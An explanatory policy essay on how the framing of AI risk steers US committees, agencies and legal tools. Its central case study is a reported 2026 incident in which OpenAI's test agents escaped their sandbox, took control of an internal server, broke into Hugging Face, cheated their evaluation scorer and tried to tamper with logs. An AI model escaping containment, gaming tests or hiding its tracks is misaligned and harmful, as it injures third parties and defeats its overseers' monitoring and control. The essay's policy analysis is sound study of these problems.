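# How the framing of AI risk decides which institutions act and which tools they use

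## How a description of harm selects an institution and a tool

Many institutions make policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and none has authority over the whole subject. In the United States they include congressional committees, federal agencies, state legislatures, state attorneys general and the courts. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", though they deal with harms as different as faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape control.

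A single practice can be described as several different harms. In algorithmic pricing, a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that this harms privacy because it relies on surveillance data, can harm people economically because some of them pay more, and can be a form of bias when the higher prices track race or religion. A privacy regulator, a consumer agency and a civil rights agency would each respond to a different description, and they have different powers.

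A description of harm is a frame that selects what the harm is, who causes it and who suffers it. The frame points towards a venue, which is an institution with the power to decide on the issue. Each venue has a jurisdiction, the subjects on which the law lets it act. Within that jurisdiction it has certain policy instruments, which may include fines, licenses, subsidies or demands for documents, but seldom all of these. Each instrument covers only some parts of a company's work. The wording of the description can therefore determine whether an official may ask what a company is training in its data centers.

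Curl and Rozenshtein treat the harm, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets as three separate choices. They are separate for someone drafting law from scratch, but few institutions ever get to do that.

### Images and venues

The standard account of how frames and venues change together comes from two American political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They observe that most issues, most of the time, stay with a small circle of specialists made up of an agency, a few members of Congress and the interest groups concerned. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* describes these circles as highly resistant to outside influence. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call a circle dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution responsible for the issue and on a supporting policy image,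 the mixture of fact and emotional appeal through which people understand the issue.

Civilian nuclear power is their best-known case. While Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in Congress controlled nuclear policy. Opponents then linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage, and that control began to collapse. Congress abolished the commission in 1974.

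Once people redefine an issue, officials who had stayed away feel qualified to act on it. These newcomers usually want change, and the attention they bring spreads the issue's new image and draws in more newcomers. If they win, they rewrite the rules and set up new institutions, which stay in place after the public has lost interest. Image and venue therefore change together, and in this theory either can change first. Getting an issue onto the agenda does not guarantee reform, since opponents often weaken proposals when decisions are made.

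Some groups go "venue shopping", which means that when one institution turns them down, they look for a friendlier one. In the United States, federalism, the separation of powers and overlapping jurisdictions slow change, but they also give groups that lose in one institution many others to try. Baumgartner and colleagues note that states sometimes act on problems that have stalled nationally. The large number of state AI bills fits that pattern, although a count of bills cannot show that their sponsors sought federal action first.

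Moving an issue to another venue uses up political capital, which is the limited time, votes and bargaining power available for passing laws. Each venue also has its own language, participants and limits. If a group fears that an AI model could help someone build a weapon and takes this concern to a consumer agency, it will have to explain the risk in terms of consumers.

### How a bill finds its committee

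In Congress, unelected officials do much of the work of matching bills to committees by subject. The House rules list the subjects each committee covers, and when a member introduces a bill, the parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, refers it to the committee whose subjects it fits. These lists overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* describes three committees with claims on trade, for example: Energy and Commerce has "foreign commerce generally", Foreign Affairs has "international economic policy", and Ways and Means has "reciprocal trade agreements".

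A bill's drafting therefore strongly affects which committee receives it. Suppose a House member wants AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. If she writes the duty into the law on unfair business practices, the bill will most likely go to Energy and Commerce. If she makes testing a condition of export licenses, the bill would more likely go to Foreign Affairs. If she gives the testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, the bill falls under Science, Space, and Technology.

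Committees expand their jurisdiction through new subjects, which no committee's list covers. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, distinguishes "statutory" jurisdiction, which is written in the rules, from "common law" jurisdiction, which builds up through referrals. When a bill is ambiguous, the parliamentarians ask where "the weight of the bill" lies and tend to choose a committee with related expertise. A former staff director told King, "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." Their decision binds later referrals on the same subject.

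King tested this on the House Commerce Committee (today's Energy and Commerce), coding 2,534 hearings from 1947 to 1990. Just after Congress rewrote the committee rules in 1946, more than 90 percent of the committee's hearing activity on bills concerned subjects in those rules. By 1974 the share had fallen to less than two-thirds. Over the whole period the committee gained 133 new issues, about three a year, and 110 of them came up together with a bill on something it already controlled. It gained jurisdiction over automobile safety in 1956 through its jurisdiction over interstate transportation. Its claim to health policy went back to quarantine at seaports and to the hospitals the government built along rivers where steamboat boilers often exploded.

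King chose to study Commerce because it had a reputation as the most expansionist committee in the House. That was a fair way to refute the belief that jurisdictions never move, but the pace he found can't be generalized to other committees. Adler and Wilkerson (2008), in *Intended Consequences*, also question his emphasis on informal turf wars over formal reforms. Neither criticism affects the finding that committees grow when a chair shows that a new problem resembles an old one. The dispute over a select committee on AI is about who gets to make that claim about AI.

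Since the reforms of 1974, the House has been able to send one bill to several committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, this broadened jurisdictions and further fragmented responsibility for policy. A 1995 rule requires the Speaker to name one committee as primary, but others can still claim the parts that fall within their jurisdiction. This gives sponsors a reason to describe the harm narrowly, because an AI bill that touches exports, consumer protection and research may need the consent of several chairs, while a bill about one kind of product may need the consent of only one.

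### What an agency can do with an old law

Agencies have much less room to extend their powers by analogy. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gave it, so once a problem falls outside its statute, the agency cannot act on it, however well its staff understand it.

In 1996, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it, which would have let it regulate both under a 1938 statute. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The majority accepted that tobacco was a grave threat to health, but held that Congress had not given the FDA power to regulate it, having passed separate tobacco laws over several decades. Congress gave the agency that power in a new statute in 2009.

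Courts used to give agencies some help in less dramatic cases. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

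*Loper Bright* left agencies' statutory powers in place. Where Congress has plainly left a judgment to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards, courts still respect the agency's choice within the limits of the law. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* also stand. An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. An agency that first claims in 2026 that a 1914 law covers the training of AI models has neither an early interpretation nor a consistent one to point to. It also faces *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance. A federal agency can still try to extend an old law to AI, but the companies affected have better reason than before to sue. A new statute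 is the surer route, but it would have to go through the committees in Congress.

### Instruments and their reach

Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, sorted the instruments of government in *The Tools of Government* (1983) by the resource each draws on: information, authority, money or organization. AI policy has examples of all four.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses information, giving companies voluntary guidance on finding and reducing risks. Illinois used authority when it prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in hiring. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 uses money, with $52 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces this program to American fears of dependence on Taiwan. The government uses organization when its own staff do the work. For example, staff at the US AI Safety Institute, which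 the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Hood also separated tools for finding things out from tools for changing behavior. Regulating an AI developer takes both. An official who cannot learn what happened can make little use of a power to fine, and a government laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in a model may have no power to delay the model's release.

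How much a tool achieves depends on what it has to cover. The hardest case is frontier oversight, which places binding duties concerning catastrophic risk on the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). It has to cover five points in a developer's work.

| Point | What happens there | What a duty could require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Computers run for weeks or months, and new abilities appear before any product exists | A safety plan, notice to a regulator, an order to stop |
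| Internal use | Staff and automated agents use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research | Risk assessment before internal use, and monitoring during it |
| Security of model weights | The company stores the numbers that make up the trained model; a thief who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards | Protection against outsiders and employees, with inspection |
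| Testing before release | The developer or an outside body measures whether the model can help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Access for independent testers, and release only after adequate results |
| Incidents | The model causes serious harm or nearly does, or a safeguard fails | A report to the government by a deadline, even if no customer suffered |

Much of a legal tool's reach depends on what triggers it. Many laws apply when a company sells something, makes a promise to a customer or injures someone. But a company can train, test and internally use a model before it has any customers, and someone can steal the weights without being a customer. A law of this kind may serve its purpose well and still not cover most of the entries in the table. There is a case for leaving these gaps. Curl and Rozenshtein, who map seven kinds of actor from chip designers to end users,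 warn that interventions become blunter the further upstream they go. A rule on training, for example, affects every later use of a model, including the harmless ones.

### Schiff's study of frames in Congress

The chain depends on frames having some effect on the people who hold these powers. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to measure one part of that effect for American AI policy. He tracked an innovation frame, which presents AI as a source of economic growth; an ethics frame, which stresses bias, opacity and other social harms; and a competition frame, which presents AI as a contest with China. His data cover January 2017 to December 2019 and consist of about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to identify the frames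 in each item, which could contain more than one.

Schiff then asked whether weeks of heavy public tweeting were also weeks of heavy tweeting by Congress. Two series that both grow for three years will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other, so he needed a model that allows for drift. Its basic form is

C_t = b·P_t + n_t

where C_t is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, P_t the number from the public, and n_t everything else that moves Congress. The model lets n_t wander from week to week instead of treating it as fresh noise each time (statisticians call this an ARIMA error structure). That leaves b to capture how far the two series rise and fall together, apart from their trends.

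A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets was associated with 1.49 more tweets from Congress in the same week, 22 percent above its average of 6.66. The increase was 20 percent for the innovation frame, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant (p = 0.149 and 0.733). In the other direction, tweeting by Congress was associated with a rise of only 2.4 percent in public tweets. Schiff also ran a second model that included the public, Congress and the newspaper together and looked for effects a week or two later. The results were similar, with public attention accounting for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's overall attention to AI.

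Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI only when it talks about the subject in general or about its economic side. The evidence that the public leads in those cases is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't lead on ethics. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, which is very little data, and an effect of 13 percent may not differ from one of 20 percent. Schiff grants that some of the ethics results come close to significance. He also warns against reading the correlations as causes, and tweets are very different from bills or votes. He did not track a frame for catastrophic risk, and notes only that an "AI safety" frame has become more prominent since.

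The trends in his data may be more informative than the regressions. In three years, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI tweets, and the competition frame from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the public, the share for ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Members of Congress do not seem to have gotten these frames mainly from the general public.

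### Whether the institution comes before the frame

The institutions themselves, and the interests around them, may shape how the harm is described. An official who controls export licenses has good reason to describe AI as a security problem. A company that expects a strict regulator in one venue has good reason to describe the issue so that another venue handles it. If this is the usual pattern, someone who already has a power or a stake looks for a description that fits it, so the institution selects the description rather than the reverse. The committee chairs King describes behaved this way. He quotes James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee in the mid-1980s, explaining that authority over the Federal Trade Commission "gets you to antitrust and regulation", and that trade was coming next.

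Guo and Zhang (2026) make a similar argument across countries in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They mapped which words occur close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" appears near "health" and "internal market" in the European Union's texts, and near "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, its counterpart *anquan* is nearest to "stability". They infer that each government's existing habits of governing shape how it understands the threat. This is plausible, but their method can't show that the habits came before that understanding. Their European sources include the AI Act itself, a law built on product certification, so the vocabulary of certification was bound to be central in the results.

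Boine argues, by contrast, that the framing shaped the policy. In her account, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, China published a national AI plan in July 2017, and American writers then cast the United States and China as rivals in a new Cold War. That story made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. The order of events supports her argument. But she also observes that a realist view of power had guided American foreign policy since the original Cold War, so the security institutions already existed and were ready to adopt a story that suited them.

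Baumgartner and colleagues had the same difficulty with crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, and federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers could not say which of the three was the primary cause. This matters to anyone who hopes to win oversight of frontier AI by describing the danger better, because the effort is worthwhile only if the description influences policy.

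Better evidence would start with dates. If the framing determines which institution acts, a new description of the harm should appear in the press and in testimony before any institution claims the issue. If institutions choose the framing, the draft bill or the claim of authority should come first. Schiff's weekly counts could be adapted to test this by replacing tweets with referrals and agency actions. Another test is to compare how several institutions respond to the same event. If the framing determines who acts, an agency whose powers do not match the prevailing description should stay out. If institutions choose the framing, few should stay out, and each should describe the event in the terms of its own statute, as the FDA did with cigarettes. The cleanest test would be a change in legal power while the technology stays the same, such as a court ruling that strips an agency of its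 authority over some use of AI. If the agency's officials soon begin to describe the danger in the terms of a different statute, their legal authority was determining the framing.

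## One AI break-in and the different agencies proposed to respond

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets software developers store and share models and code. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. By November, members of Congress had proposed at least seven bills that would cover an event of this kind. Depending on the bill, the response would come from the courts, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, NIST or a new agency. The bills differ because their sponsors describe the harm differently and prefer different powers.

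### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the public internet, but let them fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

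Trouble on that server had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By May 26, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On July 5, after the server had failed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

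The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they got into the company's production systems, where they eventually copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21.

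OpenAI then invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at the company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives their main figures: more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 carried out the attack. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

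The break-in happened during internal testing, before the company had sold or released the model that carried out most of it. A law that applies only when a company sells a product would not have covered the break-in.

### Seven bills

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes all seven bills. None had become law by mid-November, when the law firm was writing.

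| Bill and lead sponsors | Harm named | Agency | Trigger | Tool | Party bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Hacking by AI agents | Courts, with federal and state attorneys general | Reckless hacking damage, or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Criminal charges, civil liability, court orders | Operators and developers of agents |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Hacking by AI agents | Courts | A hacking incident | Lawsuits | Operators and developers of agents |
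| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Dangerous models beyond human control | Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | Orders to shut down or slow a model; incident reports | Developers of the most powerful models |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (Obernolte, Trahan) | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Orders to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
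| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Insecure use of agents by organizations | NIST | None; standards due a year after enactment | Security standards | Mainly federal contractors |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Unsafe models, and software that bypasses safety controls | NIST | Testing of a model; use of bypass software | Tests and verification; a ban on bypass software | Model developers; makers of bypass software |
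| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI that escapes human control | A new agency | Development of advanced AI | A ban, and a pause until the agency exists | Developers of advanced AI |

Several of these proposals were under way before the break-in. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft on June 4 that led to the FRONTIER Act. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the draft's safety plans, six-monthly audits and fines, but no emergency orders. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, records the FRONTIER Act's introduction on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act the same day and cited the break-in, but work on the bill may have begun earlier, since two days is little time to write one.

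Senator Mark Warner released a legislative package on July 21 that included a separate AI AGENT Act, which would give agents access to large online platforms. He had circulated a draft of that bill in June, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that he cited Hugging Face when he introduced it. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his superintelligence ban in September. Boston 25 News quotes him in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* on company leaders' admissions that they do not fully understand their technology, a much wider concern than one break-in. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act are more direct responses. Crowell & Moring gives no date for the CLAIM Act.

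Blackburn (2026), in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, also opens with the break-in, but then promotes her bills about quite different harms, those to children online and those from digital copies of people's voices. Neither bill would have given an official any power over OpenAI's tests. Politicians with a bill ready can quickly attach a new event to it, which supports the view that an institution or interest often comes before the frame.

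### What officials could have done beforehand

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have given officials the most information before July 8. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers decisions to use a model internally. They must also send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest developers, almost certainly including OpenAI, must hire a verification organization licensed by the department. This organization can demand unredacted records and must report at least twice a year. An inspector who went through OpenAI's records in June could have found the message board.

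A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. These incidents include "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a non-lawyer, reads it as covering any escape from a sandbox. If that is right, the discovery on June 27 may have started the 72-hour period, in which case a report would have been due by June 30. The discovery on July 5 would have made one due by July 8, three days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

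OpenAI could dispute both dates. It says the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and the reporting clause does not specify whether an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. An official who received the report would also have had to recognize a danger that OpenAI's staff had underestimated.

The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. OpenAI could have stopped the run on June 27, but its staff decided this was unnecessary. A required switch would have added little in that case unless somebody outside the company knew enough to order its use.

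NIST would have had a smaller role. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Josh Gottheimer, the bill's sponsor, told Axios that the standards would help companies identify agents on their networks. That might have helped Hugging Face more than OpenAI, since better monitoring could have exposed the intruders sooner.

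Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which may be the same measure as the SAFE AI Act, is a framework for testing models before deployment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the research model behind most of the attack was not meant for deployment. The attack also took place during a test, as did intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organizations, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. A law that requires more testing of hacking ability will therefore need strict rules on containment, or it could cause more escapes.

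Sanders's bill is the only one of the seven that might have prevented the break-in by keeping OpenAI from developing the model. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The agents clearly broke into secured systems. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, objects that disputes over such definitions could last for years, and proposes limits on what an agent may do, such as running code or using credentials. A regulator could check those limits more easily, but OpenAI already had network limits in place and the agents got around them.

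### What they could have done during the attack

From July 8 to July 19, the government could have done almost nothing. OpenAI had not detected the attack, so it had nothing to report, and the government had no other way to learn of it. Hugging Face did not name a culprit in its July 16 announcement. A FRONTIER Act order must identify the developer and the model, so the Secretary of Commerce could not have written one until about July 20. By then, OpenAI was beginning to contain the problem itself.

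Even with earlier warning, the Secretary would have had to show an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evasion of the developer's control. The break-in involved such conduct. The harm was probably far below the threshold, but the definition concerns risk, so the Secretary could have based the case on what the agents might do next. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

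The bill thus has a low threshold for reports and a high one for orders. The high threshold for orders protects companies from a shutdown over a minor fault, but officials may receive reports of a series of small escapes and be unable to stop the work that causes them.

Once the Secretary acts, the power is broad. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

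The Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The Washington Examiner reports in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that the department could order a company to slow a model down or switch it off. But like Commerce, the department would not have known about the attack until OpenAI noticed it.

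### What they could have done afterwards

An emergency order served on July 21 could have lasted until September 4, long enough for the government to read the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on August 26. It would also have covered modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Covering later models matters because OpenAI had trained the model while the unauthorized message board was active, and a successor might behave the same way. But the Secretary must lift an order once the imminent risk has passed, and OpenAI would have cited its containment measures as evidence that it had.

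Reporting duties would not have brought the news out much faster, since OpenAI went public two days after it detected the activity, within the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. But such duties could have changed who decided what outsiders saw. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood could examine. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, while the investigators' own web page gives it as June 26 to July 13. Both periods leave out the events of May. METR has since argued that a full investigation should trace such behavior to the training runs that reinforced it, which could take weeks or months according to *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder). The Kill Switch Act would help such an investigation because it requires companies to preserve model weights and telemetry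 (the automatic record of what a system did).

The lawsuit bills matter mainly at this stage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires that a person knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says nobody there intended the break-in. The AI Agent Accountability Act would close that gap. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

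OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew, since ExploitGym measures hacking ability. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI's own report would be damaging evidence, because in it the company concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Liability is often hard to divide. Axios (2026), in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, notes that a court may have to choose among the model's maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized the agent and the user who gave it a task. In this break-in, OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set the task, so liability is unusually easy to assign. Courts act only after the damage is done, but the threat of lawsuits could make any developer more careful before the next break-in. It could also discourage frank reports like OpenAI's, since plaintiffs could use the admissions in them.

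### One senator, several frames

The seven bills have different sponsors, so some of their differences may reflect what each sponsor already believed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has proposed AI bills about many kinds of harm, so comparing his bills keeps the sponsor constant.

When Senator Josh Hawley describes AI as a faulty product, he turns to the courts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system causes harm. He also turns to lawsuits when the harm is that companies take creative work and personal data. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from training on copyrighted material without permission and create a federal right to sue over misuse of data. He has also proposed the GUARD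 Act, on chatbots and children, and a bill that would require companies to report AI-related job losses.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 to deal with loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon. It would place a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons and classified research. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that did not comply could not release their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, published on Mondaq, describes a broader Senate draft with the same minimum fine for skipping mandatory federal evaluations.

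Of Hawley's bills, this bill would have given officials the best chance to examine OpenAI's research model before July. OpenAI planned to keep the model internal, so the ban on release would not have mattered, but the duty to hand over information could have. Energy officials could have asked for the weights and run their own tests, though they would have needed a more secure sandbox than OpenAI's.

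After the break-in, Hawley returned to the product frame. He opened an investigation of OpenAI through the Senate subcommittee he chairs, which has jurisdiction over disaster management, and held a hearing there on "rogue AI" on September 30. *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (MeriTalk) reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to talk instead about holding "the product makers accountable". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes his position as strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took care. The bill he announced the day after the hearing is milder because it makes liability depend on recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards.

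Even with Hawley as the sponsor each time, the tool changes with the harm. His co-sponsors changed too, so the harm may not be the only reason. His hearing is also an exception to the usual link between a committee and how it frames a risk. He used a subcommittee on disasters to argue for a law on hacking and liability, subjects that normally belong to the Judiciary Committee.

### One committee, one agency, or several

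Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and their leaders have to decide who will handle bills like these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, a special House panel for one subject. It also cites a November report by the news outlet Semafor that several future committee chairs resisted the idea because they did not want to give up subjects their committees now control. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers. He lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position.

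The bills on the break-in give Jeffries a reason to want one panel. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, Space, and Technology, and the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to notify four committees across the two chambers of every emergency order. The bills could also conflict. According to Trahan's summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the FRONTIER Act, but the Kill Switch Act would give much of the same power to Homeland Security. If both passed as written, a company facing a shutdown order could argue in court about which department had the right to issue it. A panel that handled both bills would be more likely to fix this conflict before they passed.

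Existing committees can coordinate when they want to. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) lists an interview with the chief executive of the AI chip maker Nvidia that three House committees planned to share. The chairs who oppose a select committee also have a better argument than protecting their own jurisdiction, which is that AI in hospitals, banks and weapons raises different problems, and the committees that deal with those sectors already know them. House select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so a new panel might hold the hearings while the existing committees kept control of the legislation.

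Congress tried a stronger version from 1946 to 1977, when a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had authority over nearly all nuclear legislation. The committee had expertise and could act quickly, but it also became part of the closed circle around civilian nuclear power that Baumgartner and Jones describe. A single AI committee could become similarly close to a few large developers, and people with other complaints would have nowhere else in Congress to go.

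The choice between one agency and several involves much the same tradeoffs. One agency could collect every incident report, keep scarce technical staff together and connect a warning in June with an attack in July. Sanders, Casar and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan want a new agency of this kind. The Trump administration has considered an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers.

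A new agency would take time to hire staff and write rules. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, developers could not continue advanced work until then, so they would have reason to want the agency set up quickly. Without such a pause, a company that dislikes oversight benefits from delay. Using the Commerce Department would be faster, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. But Commerce also promotes American business, and under the FRONTIER Act its Secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision on emergency orders. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

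The current bills expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte. A select committee would need a House vote, which Jeffries would have to win while some of his own committee chairs lobbied against him.

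## Consumer protection: the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

While the bills on the Hugging Face break-in were pending in Congress, federal and state officials turned to existing consumer protection law. The main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. These laws apply to AI companies even though they don't mention AI. But officials have to show that a company wronged consumers, and much of the dangerous work at a frontier developer happens before any consumer is involved.

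### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect a choice such as whether to buy or use the product. The FTC judges whether it is likely to mislead from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a particular group, such as children, if the company targeted that group. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

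Unfairness needs no false statement. Under a test that Congress wrote into the act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may consider public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but cannot make it the main ground for that finding. Commissioners therefore cannot call the race to build powerful AI unfair just because they think companies are moving too quickly.

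The FTC has stretched both tests to cover a new technology before. The United States has no general federal law on data security, so in the early 2000s the commission began suing companies that had promised to protect customers' data and failed. It later sued companies for poor security regardless of what they had promised. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed such an unfairness claim against a hotel group that hackers had breached three times. Keeping hackers out is similar enough to containing AI agents that the FTC would probably start from these cases.

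### How the tests apply to a frontier developer

A broken public promise is the easiest case, such as when a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release and then releases one untested. The statement is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The FTC also treats claims about safety as material, which weakens an argument the developer could make, that people who use a chatbot to write emails do not choose it for its biological weapons tests.

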